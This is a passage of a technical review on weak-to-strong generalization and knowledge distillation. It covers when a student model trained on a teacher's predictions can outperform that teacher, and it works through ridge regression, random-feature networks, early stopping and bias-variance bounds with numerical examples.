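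λ_j/(λ_j + c).

With c = 1, a coefficient with eigenvalue 9 keeps 90% of its size, while one with eigenvalue 1 keeps only half. Coefficients with smaller eigenvalues shrink more because changing them has less effect on the predictions.

A student with the same features and penalty is then trained on the teacher's predictions for many new inputs. Without a penalty, it would recover the teacher's coefficients exactly, but the penalty shrinks them again, to 81% and 25% of the original estimates.

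For example, suppose the target has a coefficient of 1 in a single signal direction with eigenvalue 9, and the unpenalised estimate from the teacher's data is exact. In k other directions with eigenvalue 1, the true coefficients are 0, but noise in the teacher's labels produces unpenalised estimates of 0.4. The teacher's coefficients are 0.9 for the signal and 0.2 for each noise direction, so its risk is 9 × 0.1² + 0.2²k = 0.09 + 0.04k. The student's coefficients are 0.81 and 0.1, so its risk is about 0.325 + 0.01k.

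| Noise directions | Teacher's risk | Student's risk | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.365 | 0.113 | −0.115 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.405 | 0.153 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.525 | 0.273 | 0.365 |
| 40 | 1.69 | 0.725 | 0.473 | 0.965 |

The second round of shrinking adds 0.235 to the error in the signal direction and removes 0.03 in each noise direction, so the student is more accurate than the teacher when there are at least eight noise directions (k ≥ 8). With four noise directions, the misfit is almost equal to the student's loss.

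Like the penalised students discussed earlier, this student is the projection of its teacher onto a ball, the set of functions whose squared coefficients sum to no more than the student's own. The student's sum is 0.656 + 0.01k and the target's is 1, so the ball excludes the target up to k = 34. In that range the class is convex but realisability fails, so the projection theorem does not guarantee a gain, although the student outperforms its teacher from k = 8. From k = 35 the ball contains the target, and the gain must be at least the misfit.

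The example favours the student because the signal lies in the strong direction. Suppose instead that the signal lies in a direction with eigenvalue 1 and the noise in directions with eigenvalue 9, with the coefficients rescaled so that signal and noise contribute as much to the unpenalised predictions as before. The student then needs 115 noise directions to beat the teacher, instead of 8.

### Repeated retraining

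Self-distillation means training a model on the predictions of another model with the same architecture. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) analysed repeated self-distillation in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. Their model is the smoothest function whose mean squared error on the training labels stays within a tolerance ε. Fitting it multiplies each direction of the labels by d/(c + d), where d is the direction's eigenvalue. Each further round multiplies by another factor of this form.

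Unlike in the example above, the student is trained on the same inputs as its teacher, and c changes from round to round because the tolerance is fixed while the labels shrink. Once the mean square of the labels falls to ε, the zero function is within the tolerance, and the model collapses to zero.

A few rounds of retraining can remove noise, but more rounds remove too much signal. In the example with 20 noise directions, the risks of the teacher and the next three models are 0.89, 0.525, 0.711 and 1.08. With 60 noise directions they are 2.49, 0.925, 0.811 and 1.10, so the risk keeps falling through the second retraining and rises at the third.

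Retraining has a different effect from a single fit with a stronger penalty. Two fits with a penalty of 1 and a single fit with a penalty of 3 both cut the noise coefficients to a quarter, but the two fits leave 81% of the signal, compared with 75% after the single fit. However large the penalty, a single fit can raise the ratio of the signal coefficient to a noise coefficient by a factor of at most 9, the ratio of their eigenvalues. Each fit with a penalty of 1 raises it by a factor of 1.8, so four fits raise it by a factor of 10.5. Mobahi and colleagues prove that the advantage of strong directions keeps growing with repeated fits, and that loosening the tolerance in a single fit does not reproduce this growth.

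They also ran chains of more than ten rounds with ResNet and VGG image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Test accuracy first rose and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels declined. Models trained only once and stopped at the same training loss differed in test accuracy from the retrained models, as the analysis predicts. The theory makes no assumption about the target, so it describes how retraining smooths the labels but cannot predict whether the risk will fall.

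### Teachers that already have the right penalty

If the student only corrects a teacher's ridge penalty that was too small, a developer with some true labels could tune that penalty instead of training a student. Moniri and Hassani (2025) studied when this correction is the only source of gain in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Teacher and student are both ridge regressions. The inputs are Gaussian, their covariance has equal eigenvalues, and the target's coefficients are random. The results hold in the limit where the number of features and both sample sizes grow in fixed proportion.

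The best penalty for the teacher is then the variance of the label noise times the ratio of features to training examples. With a noise variance of 1, 500 features and 1,000 labels, it is 0.5. If the teacher's penalty is at least this large, no penalty on the student produces a gain. If it is smaller, the result depends on how many labels the student has:

- With more labels than features, any sufficiently small penalty on the student produces a gain.
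- With fewer labels than features, the penalty may have to lie between two positive limits, and for some settings no penalty works.

When the target's coefficients are random and Gaussian with equal variance, the student cannot beat a teacher that uses the best ridge penalty. Such a teacher computes the coefficients' expected values given its data, and no other estimate from those data has lower expected squared error. The student is trained only on the teacher's predictions, which contain no further information about the target.

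When the eigenvalues are unequal or the target is uneven, a student trained on the teacher's labels can have lower risk than a teacher fit by ordinary ridge regression, whatever the teacher's penalty. In the example with 20 noise directions, the teacher's risk is at least 0.65 at every penalty, but the student's risk is 0.525.

In Moniri and Hassani's second route to a gain, the student penalises some directions more than others. If these penalty weights suit the target, the student can beat a teacher whose ordinary ridge penalty is already optimal. They argue that a student might get such weights from its architecture or pretraining, which would give it information the teacher lacked, even though it was never trained on true labels.

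### Too few labels to copy the teacher

Suppose there is no penalty and the student has fewer labels than features. Many weight vectors then fit every label exactly. The usual choice is the smallest one, which gradient descent also reaches when it starts from zero. This choice acts much like a ridge penalty. On average, in high dimensions, it multiplies each direction by about λ/(λ + τ), where τ is set so that these factors add up to the number of labels. Fewer labels mean a larger τ and more shrinking.

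Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that this can be enough for a gain. Their teacher and student use Gaussian inputs, the same p features and the same training rule, with no penalty or early stopping. The teacher learns from n < p noisy labels, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions on m new inputs. If m is at least p, the student reproduces the teacher exactly. Otherwise, it keeps only the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in the m-dimensional space spanned by the new inputs.

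When all the eigenvalues are equal, this space points in a random direction and keeps a share m/p of signal and noise alike. The student's expected risk is then

(m/p) × the teacher's risk + (1 − m/p) × the risk of always predicting zero.

A gain would therefore require a teacher that does worse than predicting zero for every input, which does not happen in the paper's setting when the number of features is large.

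When the eigenvalues are unequal, the student keeps more of the directions with large eigenvalues. Zeinalpour and Najafi set the i-th eigenvalue to i^−α and gave the target random coefficients of equal variance, so its signal is concentrated in those directions. They ran 1,000 simulations per setting, with 400 features and 200 labels for the teacher.

| Decay α | Noise variance | Numbers of teacher labels m at which the student won |
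|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | above about 17 |
| 1.8 | 2 | all |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | above about 38 |
| 2.2 | 2 | up to 2, and above about 29 |

In every row the gain disappears at m = 400, where the student copies the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi describe the values of m at which the student beats the teacher as an intermediate range, but the lower end of that range can be very low. They prove that, in the limit of many features, the student beats the teacher at any fixed fraction m/p below 1 when α is between 1 and 2. When α is between 2 and about 2.41, m/p must also exceed a critical value, which is about 8% for α = 2.2 and a noise variance of 0.5.

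The range has a clearer lower and upper limit in their second model, where each network has its own set of random features and the teacher errs because it has too few. In one example, the input has 400 coordinates, 20 of which carry the signal, and the teacher has 16 random features while the student has 320. Their formulas predict a gain when the student has between about 45 and 143 labels, and again above about 650. In the first range, the student has too few labels to learn the teacher's error. In the second, the student is limited by its number of features, and more labels only make its fit more precise. Between the two ranges, the fitted weights become very unstable as the number of labels passes the student's number of features.

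A larger class therefore doesn't always require a smaller sample to avoid copying, and more labels aren't always better. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar pattern in language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025) found that adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. This finding fits the theory but doesn't establish the cause.

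### The best teacher for a student with few labels

A student that shrinks the coefficients in every direction would benefit from labels that compensate for the shrinking. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, derived the linear teacher that gives such a student the lowest risk. The inputs are again Gaussian, and the student fits fewer labels than it has features, without a penalty. The best teacher amplifies the target's coefficients in strong directions, where the student would otherwise learn too little, and reduces them in weak directions, where it would otherwise pick up more error than signal.

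For eigenvalues that fall as 1/i² and a student with 200 labels, the paper's formulas give a change from exaggerating to reducing at about the 127th direction. If the teacher can only keep or drop the target's features, it should drop those beyond about the 198th. A teacher that lacks weak features can therefore help the student more than the true labels would.

This is an improvement over training the same student on true labels, so the student can still be worse than its teacher. The advantage disappears if all the eigenvalues are equal or if the student has more labels than features. Even the best teacher does not make the risk fall at a faster rate as the student's sample grows, at least for the power-law targets Ildiz and colleagues analysed.

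Building the best teacher requires knowing the target's coefficients, so an ordinary teacher is unlikely to provide these benefits. When Ildiz and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with labels from small convolutional networks, the student beat all of its teachers but did not match a ResNet-50 trained on the true labels.

### Shared and unshared directions

So far the teacher and student have mostly had the same features. In weak-to-strong experiments they are different pretrained networks, and the relation between their features determines which errors the student inherits.

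Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, assume that both networks' frozen features are good enough to represent the target almost exactly, so that the teacher's error comes mainly from noise in its n labels. The teacher's features span d_w directions and the student's span d_s. A number d_o measures their overlap, with partly aligned directions counting as fractions. Neither model has a penalty. If the student trains on N teacher labels, the part of its risk caused by label noise is

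σ²/(n − d_w − 1) × [d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)],

where σ² is the variance of the noise. For the teacher, the expression in brackets is simply d_w.

The student inherits all the noise in shared directions, and more teacher labels do not reduce it. Noise in unshared directions is unrelated to the student's features, so it acts like independent random error and averages out as N grows. Dong and colleagues give the example of a teacher that recognises a car's brand from its overall design and a student that uses the logo. The teacher's mistakes about design are nearly unrelated to the logo, so they do not teach the student a wrong rule about logos.

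Dong and colleagues ran synthetic experiments with d_w = 200, d_s = 100 and N = 10,000. At these dimensions, an overlap of 10 leaves the student with 6% of the teacher's noise, and an overlap of 90 leaves it with 46%. With the larger overlap, students still beat their teachers but did not beat the same student trained directly on the teacher's n true labels. When the label noise was about as small as the error from imperfect features, students could do worse than their teachers.

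The formula's finite-sample error term is much smaller than the one in Charikar and colleagues' theorem, because the unshared noise falls as 1/N, while their complexity term falls only as the inverse fourth root of the sample size. But the formula assumes a much more specific model of the data and of the teacher's errors.

Xue and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about overlap for teachers whose features miss part of the target. They compare the student with an identical one trained on true labels, and show that the mean squared difference between the two is approximately

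(1/N)‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖².

Here y is the vector of true labels on the student's N inputs. Multiplying by P_w keeps what the teacher's main features can express, so (I − P_w)y is what the teacher misses. Multiplying by P_s then keeps the part of this remainder that the student's main features can express. Features that only the student has are therefore harmful, because the student learns to reproduce the teacher's omissions on them.

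The two results concern different errors, but in both the student inherits whatever part of the teacher's error its own features can express. A student with different features avoids the error from label noise, because that error lies along the teacher's features. However, the student may be able to represent signal that the teacher's features miss, and it will then learn from the teacher's labels to leave that signal out. A developer cannot tell from the feature overlap alone which effect will be larger, unless the teacher's labels are known to be very noisy or its features are known to be poor.

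P_s and P_w also act like ridge regression, multiplying each direction by λ/(λ + β + γ), where β is the explicit penalty and γ is an implicit penalty from the network's many weak, nearly random features. In Xue and colleagues' worked example, these features let the student fit its teacher's labels almost perfectly without copying the teacher on new inputs.

Statisticians call this benign overfitting. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, had already used it to explain a gain in a classification problem with Gaussian inputs that have a few strong directions and very many weak ones. According to Moniri and Hassani, the teacher in that problem cannot fit the target, and the student's features are better aligned with the target. The student either generalises well or does no better than random guessing, depending on the number of teacher labels.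 Xue and colleagues obtain benign overfitting for a broader range of features, under a condition on how the two models' features are related.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers both missing signal and label noise. Its teacher and student are linear models trained by gradient descent that uses each example once. Such training learns strong directions first, so at any point the student has learned some directions and barely started on others. In the bound on the student's risk, the teacher's error counts in full in the directions the student has learned and much less in those it has not yet learned. Another term, which more teacher labels do not remove, accounts for signal that the student could represent but the teacher cannot.

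Wu and colleagues prove that a student trained on enough examples has lower expected risk than its teacher if both models can represent the target and the target lies in a few strong directions. The gain can be very small. With a fixed step size, a student that trains for long enough also learns the teacher's noise, so its risk is lowest partway through training, much as it is for random-feature networks stopped early. The result also covers self-distillation, since it does not require the student to have better features than the teacher.

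### Gaussian inputs and fixed features

| Analysis | Assumption about the inputs or features | What prevents an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mobahi and colleagues | none about their distribution | tolerance for training error |
| Moniri and Hassani, ridge results | Gaussian, equal eigenvalues | penalty |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi | Gaussian | few labels or few features |
| Ildiz and colleagues | Gaussian | few labels |
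| Dong and colleagues | Gaussian for the exact formula | different features |
| Xue and colleagues | a well-estimated main part and a nearly random remainder | different features, penalty |
| Wu and Sahai | Gaussian, a few strong directions | different features |
| Wu and colleagues | a limit on extreme values | incomplete training |

The general mechanism probably doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption. Dong and colleagues' formula holds, up to constant factors, for features whose extreme values are no more common than a Gaussian's, and the last analysis in the table gives a similar division between inherited and filtered error under a weaker condition. Exact thresholds, such as the critical number of labels or the best penalty for a teacher, are less certain to carry over.

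The assumption of fixed features is a more serious restriction, and every result in the table depends on it. Several of these papers justify the assumption by citing evidence that fine-tuning language models is approximately linear. The earlier comparisons showed that approximate linearity is plausible only for some short fine-tuning runs.

Moniri and Hassani drop the assumption in their third explanation of how a student can improve on its teacher. They study two-layer networks whose first layer is trained for a single gradient step, on a target with an easy part specific to the task and a hard part common to many tasks. The teacher learns only the easy part. A student that already knows the hard part from pretraining can learn the easy part from the teacher's labels without losing the hard part. The gain comes from knowledge the teacher never had, so it would remain even if the teacher's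 labels contained no noise. This may be closer to what happens in large pretrained models. Moniri and Hassani note that Burns and colleagues obtained substantially larger gains by updating a network's features than by training only a linear head, a difference that the fixed-feature results do not explain.

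## Random-feature networks stopped early

A larger student can also outperform its teacher when neither model is pretrained and the labels contain no noise. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* for two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The student is wider than the teacher, and the gain comes from stopping the student's training early.

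A random-feature network with m hidden units computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_i w_i relu(u_i·x),

where the vectors u_i are random and training changes only the output weights w_i. The teacher minimises its risk over the whole distribution of inputs, so its only source of error is its small number of units. The student is much wider, and the formulas below treat it as infinitely wide. It starts with all its output weights at zero and reduces its misfit by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

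Because only the output weights are trained, the training objective is convex and the student's function class is a convex set. The projection theorem therefore applies to a student trained to convergence, but such a student copies its teacher and does not improve on it. In Medvedev and colleagues' simulations, the improvement also disappears when the student trains for too long.

### What the student has learned at time T

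The random units determine a set of uncorrelated components into which any function can be split. Each component has an eigenvalue λ_j, which sets how fast gradient flow learns it. If t_j is the size of component j in the teacher's function, its size in the student's function at time T is

s_j(T) = (1 − e^(−λ_j T)) t_j.

The factor in brackets rises from 0 to 1, sooner for components with larger eigenvalues. As in ridge regression, where the factor is λ/(λ + c), the student outperforms its teacher if the target lies mostly in components with large eigenvalues and the teacher's error lies mostly in components with small ones.

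For example, suppose two components, *a* and *b*, each have a mean square of 1, and the target is *a*. The teacher has a single hidden unit, whose output is proportional to 3*a* + *b*. Its best fit to the target is 0.9*a* + 0.3*b*, so its risk is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.1. Let the eigenvalues be 1 for *a* and 0.01 for *b*, so the student learns *a* 100 times faster than *b*.

Another draw of the random unit might have mixed in −b instead of b, making the teacher 0.9a − 0.3b. If the two draws are equally likely, the student's risk is the sum of the squared bias, which is the error of the average student, and the variance, which is the mean squared difference between individual students and that average.

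| Time T | Squared bias | Variance | Student's risk | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1858 | 0.0000 | 0.1858 | −0.0858 | 0.1978 |
| 3 | 0.0210 | 0.0001 | 0.0210 | 0.0790 | 0.0868 |
| 7 | 0.0102 | 0.0004 | 0.0106 | 0.0894 | 0.0782 |
| 30 | 0.0100 | 0.0060 | 0.0160 | 0.0840 | 0.0494 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0360 | 0.0460 | 0.0540 | 0.0122 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

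The bias falls as the student learns a, and the variance rises as it learns the teacher's error in b. The risk is lowest shortly after T = 7, when the student has learned nearly all of the teacher's a and very little of its b.

A developer cannot find this time from the misfit, because the misfit is the training loss and falls throughout. The misfit is also too high to be a valid lower bound on the gain at T = 1 and T = 3, though it is valid in the later rows. This is because stopping at time T gives the same student as training to the end with a penalty of 1/(e^(λ_j T) − 1) on the square of each component. Like other penalised students, the stopped student is the projection of its teacher onto a smaller convex set. In this example the set is an ellipse that contains the target only from shortly after T = 4, so the theorem's guarantee applies only from then on.

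Stopping early helps only if the teacher makes errors that the student would otherwise copy. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) analyse a teacher without such errors, which uses all the input variables and predicts the true average label. The student receives only some of the variables. For a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression, they prove that the student converges to the same solution whether it trains on the teacher's predictions or on true labels. It converges faster on the teacher's predictions because they lack the random variation of individual labels. They found a similar speed-up when a small GPT-2 model learned from a medium-sized one, and it was largest on the least predictable text.

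### Why the risk cannot fall much below the square of the teacher's

In the example, the student's lowest risk is 0.0106, just above 0.01, the square of the teacher's risk. The teacher gives the target component a size of 0.9 instead of 1. The student multiplies that by a factor of at most 1, so its error in this component is at least 0.1.

Medvedev and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If L is the teacher's risk, and the target is scaled so that always predicting zero has a risk of 1, the student's risk is at least ¾L² at every stopping time. The limit follows from two facts:

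- The teacher is the best fit to the target that its features allow, so its error is uncorrelated with its predictions. This gives E[gt] = E[t²] = 1 − L.
- Each component of the student is between 0 and 1 times the teacher's, so E[s²] ≤ E[st].

Geometrically, the second fact places the student inside a ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to the teacher. The ball's centre is t/2 and its radius is ½√(1 − L). By the first fact, the target's distance from the centre is ½√(1 + 3L), so the target lies outside the ball. The student's root-mean-square error is therefore at least

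½(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L)).

The square of this expression is at least ¾L² for every L and is close to L² when L is small. If the teacher's risk is 0.9, only slightly better than predicting zero, the student's risk is at least about 0.6.

This argument doesn't use the student's features, so the limit also holds when they come from pretraining or are more informative than the teacher's, as Medvedev and colleagues point out. But the student has to start from the zero function, because a student that starts from a function already resembling the target may lie outside the ball.

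Training a chain of students, each starting from zero and learning from the one before, can improve on the limit only slightly. No student's predictions have a larger mean square than the original teacher's, so by the triangle inequality the last student's risk is at least (1 − √(1 − L))², which is never less than L²/4.

### When the student reaches the limit

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that, for ReLU networks and polynomial targets on a sphere, the student's risk is at most a constant times L^1.49 if the teacher is wide enough. They obtain an exponent of 2 for a second model, with linear activations, which Zeinalpour and Najafi later adopted.

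Later work suggests that ReLU students can also reach the exponent 2. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies inputs and first-layer weights spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where the components are polynomials grouped by degree. There are about d^k components of degree k, and the student takes time of order d^(k+1) to learn them. The ReLU kernel has no components of odd degree above 1, so after degree 2 the student next learns degree 4, which takes about d² times as long.

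A teacher with d^α units can fit components of degree below α. If the target has a single degree k below α, the teacher's risk is of order d^(−(α−k)). Oliveira and Paquette find a stopping time at which the student's risk is of the order of the teacher's risk squared. With d = 100, a target of degree 2 and a teacher with a million units (d³), the teacher's risk is of order 1/100 and the student's is of order 1/10,000. The upper bound of Medvedev and colleagues would show an improvement here only if the teacher had more than about 100 million units (d⁴). The squared-risk result also covers tanh and sigmoid activations, for the degrees they can represent.

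The student can have lower risk than its teacher over a range of stopping times. Suppose the target has degree 2 and the teacher has d⁵ units, so the teacher's risk is of order d⁻³. Stopping once the student has learned degree 2 gives a risk of order d⁻⁶. Stopping after degree 4 raises the risk to order d⁻⁵, and stopping after degree 6 raises it to order d⁻³, the same as the teacher's. Stopping before the student has learned degree 2 leaves most of the target unlearned.

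These results depend on a Gaussian universality assumption. The random features are nonlinear functions of vectors on a sphere, but the derivation treats them as Gaussian variables with the same covariances. Oliveira and Paquette assume that the ratio of the networks' actual risks to those predicted by the resulting formulas approaches 1 as d grows. Other researchers have proved related results for models trained in a single stage, but the two-stage case remains open. In simulations with a degree-2 target and d³ teacher units, the formulas closely matched the measured risks at d = 8, 16 and 28. This supports the assumption for one simple target in fairly low dimensions.

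The theorems of Medvedev and colleagues do not need this assumption. They hold with high probability for actual random features in a fixed dimension, but their exponent for ReLU networks is lower. So a large gain is well established in this model, but the exact exponent for ReLU networks depends on the assumption.

### Targets the teacher cannot fully represent

A student that only shrinks its teacher's components cannot add a component that the teacher lacks. Oliveira and Paquette give an example in which the teacher has d³ units and the target is mostly of degree 2, with a degree-4 part whose share of the target's mean square is of order 1/d. The teacher has far too few units to fit the d⁴ components of degree 4, so it misses almost all of that part. Its error on the degree-2 part is also of order 1/d.

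Early stopping can remove nearly all of the degree-2 error, but the missing part contributes an error of order 1/d at every stopping time. If each error contributes 0.01, the teacher's risk is 0.02 and the student's is at best about 0.01. Increasing d lowers both risks but never improves their ratio by more than a constant factor. The student's class contains the target here, so the student is limited by the information in the labels, not by its capacity.

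The target's components may have different best stopping times, even when the teacher can represent the whole target. Suppose the teacher has d⁵ units and the degree-4 part makes up only about d⁻⁵ of the target. The teacher's risk L is of order d⁻³, so the quadratic limit would allow a student risk of order d⁻⁶. Stopping before the student learns the degree-4 part leaves an error of order d⁻⁵. Continuing until the student has learned it removes that error but adds about as much by copying the teacher's degree-4 mistakes. The student's best possible risk is therefore of order d⁻⁵, or L^(5/3).

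When the teacher can represent every component, a gain that grows with d is still guaranteed if the student stops training after it learns the highest degree in the target but before it learns the degrees at the edge of the teacher's capacity. To choose when to stop, a developer needs to know which degrees the target contains or have some true labels for testing.

### Faster improvement with more true labels

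A scaling law describes how quickly a model's risk falls as its training data grows. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu and colleagues study whether the student's risk can fall at a faster rate than its teacher's as the number n of true labels grows. Both models are random-feature networks with a ridge penalty, and the teacher trains on noisy labels. The eigenvalues and the target's coefficients follow power laws.

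The student can have a better rate only if it effectively fits fewer directions of the data than its teacher. For example, suppose the k-th eigenvalue is k⁻² and the k-th target coefficient is k^(−1.5). A teacher trained on n true labels, with more features than labels and almost no penalty, fits about n directions. It learns so much label noise that its risk does not fall as n grows. A student with a suitable penalty, trained on at least n of this teacher's labels, fits only about n^(1/3) directions. Its risk falls as n^(−2/3), which is the best rate any method can guarantee for such targets. Increasing n from a thousand to a million would reduce the student's risk by a factor of about 100.

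This is consistent with the quadratic limit, under which a student's risk can approach zero only if its teacher's does, because that limit assumes the teacher's error comes from its restricted features. If the error is instead noise uncorrelated with the target, the ball around t/2 reaches the target, and removing the noise can bring the student arbitrarily close to the target.

Wu and colleagues' other results depend on how the teacher falls short:

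- If the teacher has the best possible penalty and enough features, no student achieves a better rate.
- If label noise dominates the teacher's error, some choice of student size and penalty always gives a better rate. When the student has unlimited teacher labels, it must be narrower than its teacher.
- If the teacher's error comes mainly from what it has failed to fit, the student can still have a better rate under narrower conditions, even when the true labels are noiseless. In this case the student must be wider than its teacher.

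Ildiz and colleagues found no improvement in the rate for regression without a penalty, so the penalty matters here. Wu and colleagues' risk formulas closely matched simulations, including ones of random-feature networks trained on handwritten digits. They note that their analysis does not directly cover early stopping, although it is similar to a ridge penalty.

### What fixed features leave out

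These models reasonably describe a wide network in the lazy regime, or a new output layer trained on frozen features. In both cases, gradient descent learns some components much faster than others, so a student stopped early may not learn the teacher's errors in the slower components.

When all the layers of a deep network are trained, the components and their speeds can change during training. A random-feature network needs more than about d⁴ units to fit a degree-4 polynomial of a d-dimensional input, even if the polynomial depends on only one direction of that input. Training the first layer lets a network find that direction. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that two-layer networks can learn a broad class of functions of a few directions from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. The first layer has to train for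 more than a constant number of steps to do this most efficiently. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) reviews work in which even one training step on the first layer can greatly improve on random features.

A student's features can adapt to the teacher's errors as well as to the target, and the random-feature theorems do not determine which the student would learn first. Early stopping can still help when the features adapt, as Oh and colleagues found for a convolutional student, but the best time to stop depends on how the features develop.

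The quadratic limit extends to deep networks more readily than the gain does, because its proof requires only E[gt] = E[t²] and E[s²] ≤ E[st]. Suppose both networks have a linear output layer and train on squared loss, without a penalty, to a stationary point over the whole input distribution. Rescaling a network's output weights then cannot reduce its loss to first order, so E[gt] = E[t²] for the teacher and E[s²] = E[st] for the student. The student's risk is therefore at least ¾L², whatever features the networks learned and wherever the student started.

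A pretrained student can avoid this limit if its training stops before it reaches a stationary point. It may predict the target accurately before it sees any of the teacher's labels, and further training could then make it worse.

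## Bounds that average over teachers instead of assuming convexity

Retraining the teacher on different examples or from a different random start would give it different errors. The projection theorem compares one student with one teacher, so it does not use this variation. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao, Wang and Liu treat the teacher as a random draw from all the teachers that training could have produced and compare average risks over those draws. Their theorem does not require the student's function class to be convex or to contain the target.

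### The average of the teachers behind a student

Suppose there is only one input, so each model is a single number, and the target is 10. Training produces a teacher that outputs 7, 9, 11 or 13, each with probability 1/4. The student can output only 8 or 12, and it outputs whichever is closer to its teacher's label. The student's model class isn't convex and doesn't contain the target.

| Teacher | Student | Teacher's risk | Student's risk | Misfit | Gain |
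|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 11 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 13 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The average gain equals the average misfit, as it does for an unrestricted linear head with a realisable target. This is because a student of 8 could have come from a teacher of 7 or 9, and the average of those two teachers is also 8. Xu and colleagues call this average the posterior mean teacher. It weights each teacher that could have led to a given student by its probability given that student.

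Write m for the posterior mean teacher of the student s. For squared loss, the theorem is

E[risk(s)] ≤ E[risk(t)] − E[misfit] + 2√(E[risk(s)] × E[d(s,m)]),

where E now averages over teachers and all other randomness in training. The last term is the remainder. A more general version covers other Bregman divergences, including KL.

The proof for squared loss starts from the same identity as the projection proof, rearranged:

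d(s,g) = d(t,g) − d(s,t) + 2E[(g − s)(t − s)].

Fix the student and average over the teachers that could have led to it. In the last term, g and s stay the same while t varies, so the average replaces t with m:

2E[(g − s)(m − s)].

If the student equals its posterior mean teacher, this term is zero, and the average gain equals the average misfit. Otherwise, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the term by the remainder.

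The theorem does not need to assume convexity or realisability, because averaging is itself a projection. The projection is onto the set of all rules that assign a function to each possible student. This set is convex whatever the student's architecture, since a weighted average of two rules is another rule. It also contains the target, as the rule that assigns g to every student. Both conditions therefore hold automatically. The rule closest to the teacher on average is the one that assigns m, so the guarantee is for m, and the student benefits only if it is close to m.

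### How close the student has to be

The remainder contains the student's own risk, which is the quantity that the theorem is supposed to bound. For squared loss, we can remove it. Let V be the average of d(t,m), which measures how much the teachers behind the same student differ from one another. The average teacher's risk is then the average risk of m plus V, and the average misfit is the average of d(s,m) plus V. Substituting both into the theorem and taking averages throughout gives

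√risk(s) ≤ √risk(m) + √d(s,m).

This is the triangle inequality for the student, its posterior mean teacher and the target. It guarantees an average gain if

d(s,m) + 2√(risk(m) × d(s,m)) < V.

In the example, d(s,m) is 0 and V is 1, so the condition holds. Suppose the student could output 8 or 13 instead. Teachers of 11 and 13 would then both lead to a student of 13, for which the posterior mean teacher is 12. The average misfit rises to 1.5, and the student's average risk rises to 6.5, compared with 5 for the teachers. The left side of the condition is now about 3.3, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee.

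V is zero if every teacher leads to a different student, because m is then the teacher itself. This can easily happen when the student is flexible. If the training labels can be recovered from the student's weights, and those labels are enough to identify the teacher, then the weights identify the teacher too.

Xu and colleagues point out that the remainder approaches zero as the misfit does. This alone does not guarantee a gain, because the remainder can shrink as slowly as the square root of the misfit. When the student's risk is 1 and the misfit is 0.01, for example, the remainder can be as large as 0.2.

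### The ridge regression example

Xu and colleagues prove in one setting that the student approaches its posterior mean teacher. The inputs are Gaussian with d features of equal variance, scaled so that a linear model with weight vector w has a mean squared output of ‖w‖²/d. The teacher is linear, and its weights are independent normal variables with variance B around a mean vector whose length stays bounded as d grows. The student is a linear random-feature network trained with a fixed ridge penalty on the teacher's labels for n inputs. As d grows, n/d approaches a limit γ between 0 and 1, and the number of hidden units grows faster than d.

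With so many hidden units, the penalty has almost no effect. As in Zeinalpour and Najafi's analysis, the student learns the teacher's weights only in the n directions that its training inputs span, and acts as if the weights in the other d − n directions were zero. The misfit comes from those unlearned directions, so it approaches B(1 − γ).

The student contains no information about the teacher's weights in those other directions, so the best guess for them is their mean. When d is large, that mean contributes almost nothing to the output, and setting the weights to zero is nearly as good. The student therefore approaches its posterior mean teacher, and the remainder approaches zero. If B = 1 and γ = 0.5, the misfit and the gain both approach 0.5.

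The gain is the same for every fixed target of bounded size, because the teachers' average output tends to zero and each teacher is essentially noise. If the target has a mean square of 1, always predicting zero has a risk of 1, the teacher has a risk of 2, and the student, which discards half of the noise, has a risk of 1.5. This agrees with Zeinalpour and Najafi's result for equal eigenvalues, where a student could outperform its teacher only if the teacher was worse than predicting zero.

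The outcome changes if the teachers are informative. Suppose the average teacher equals the target and has a mean square of μ that does not vanish as d grows. The student still loses half of the signal along with half of the noise. With B = 1 and γ = 0.5, the results are:

| Risk of predicting zero (μ) | Teacher's risk | Student's risk | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
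| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

In the last row, the teacher is much better than predicting zero, and the student is much worse than its teacher. The theorem's bound on the mean vector excludes this case.

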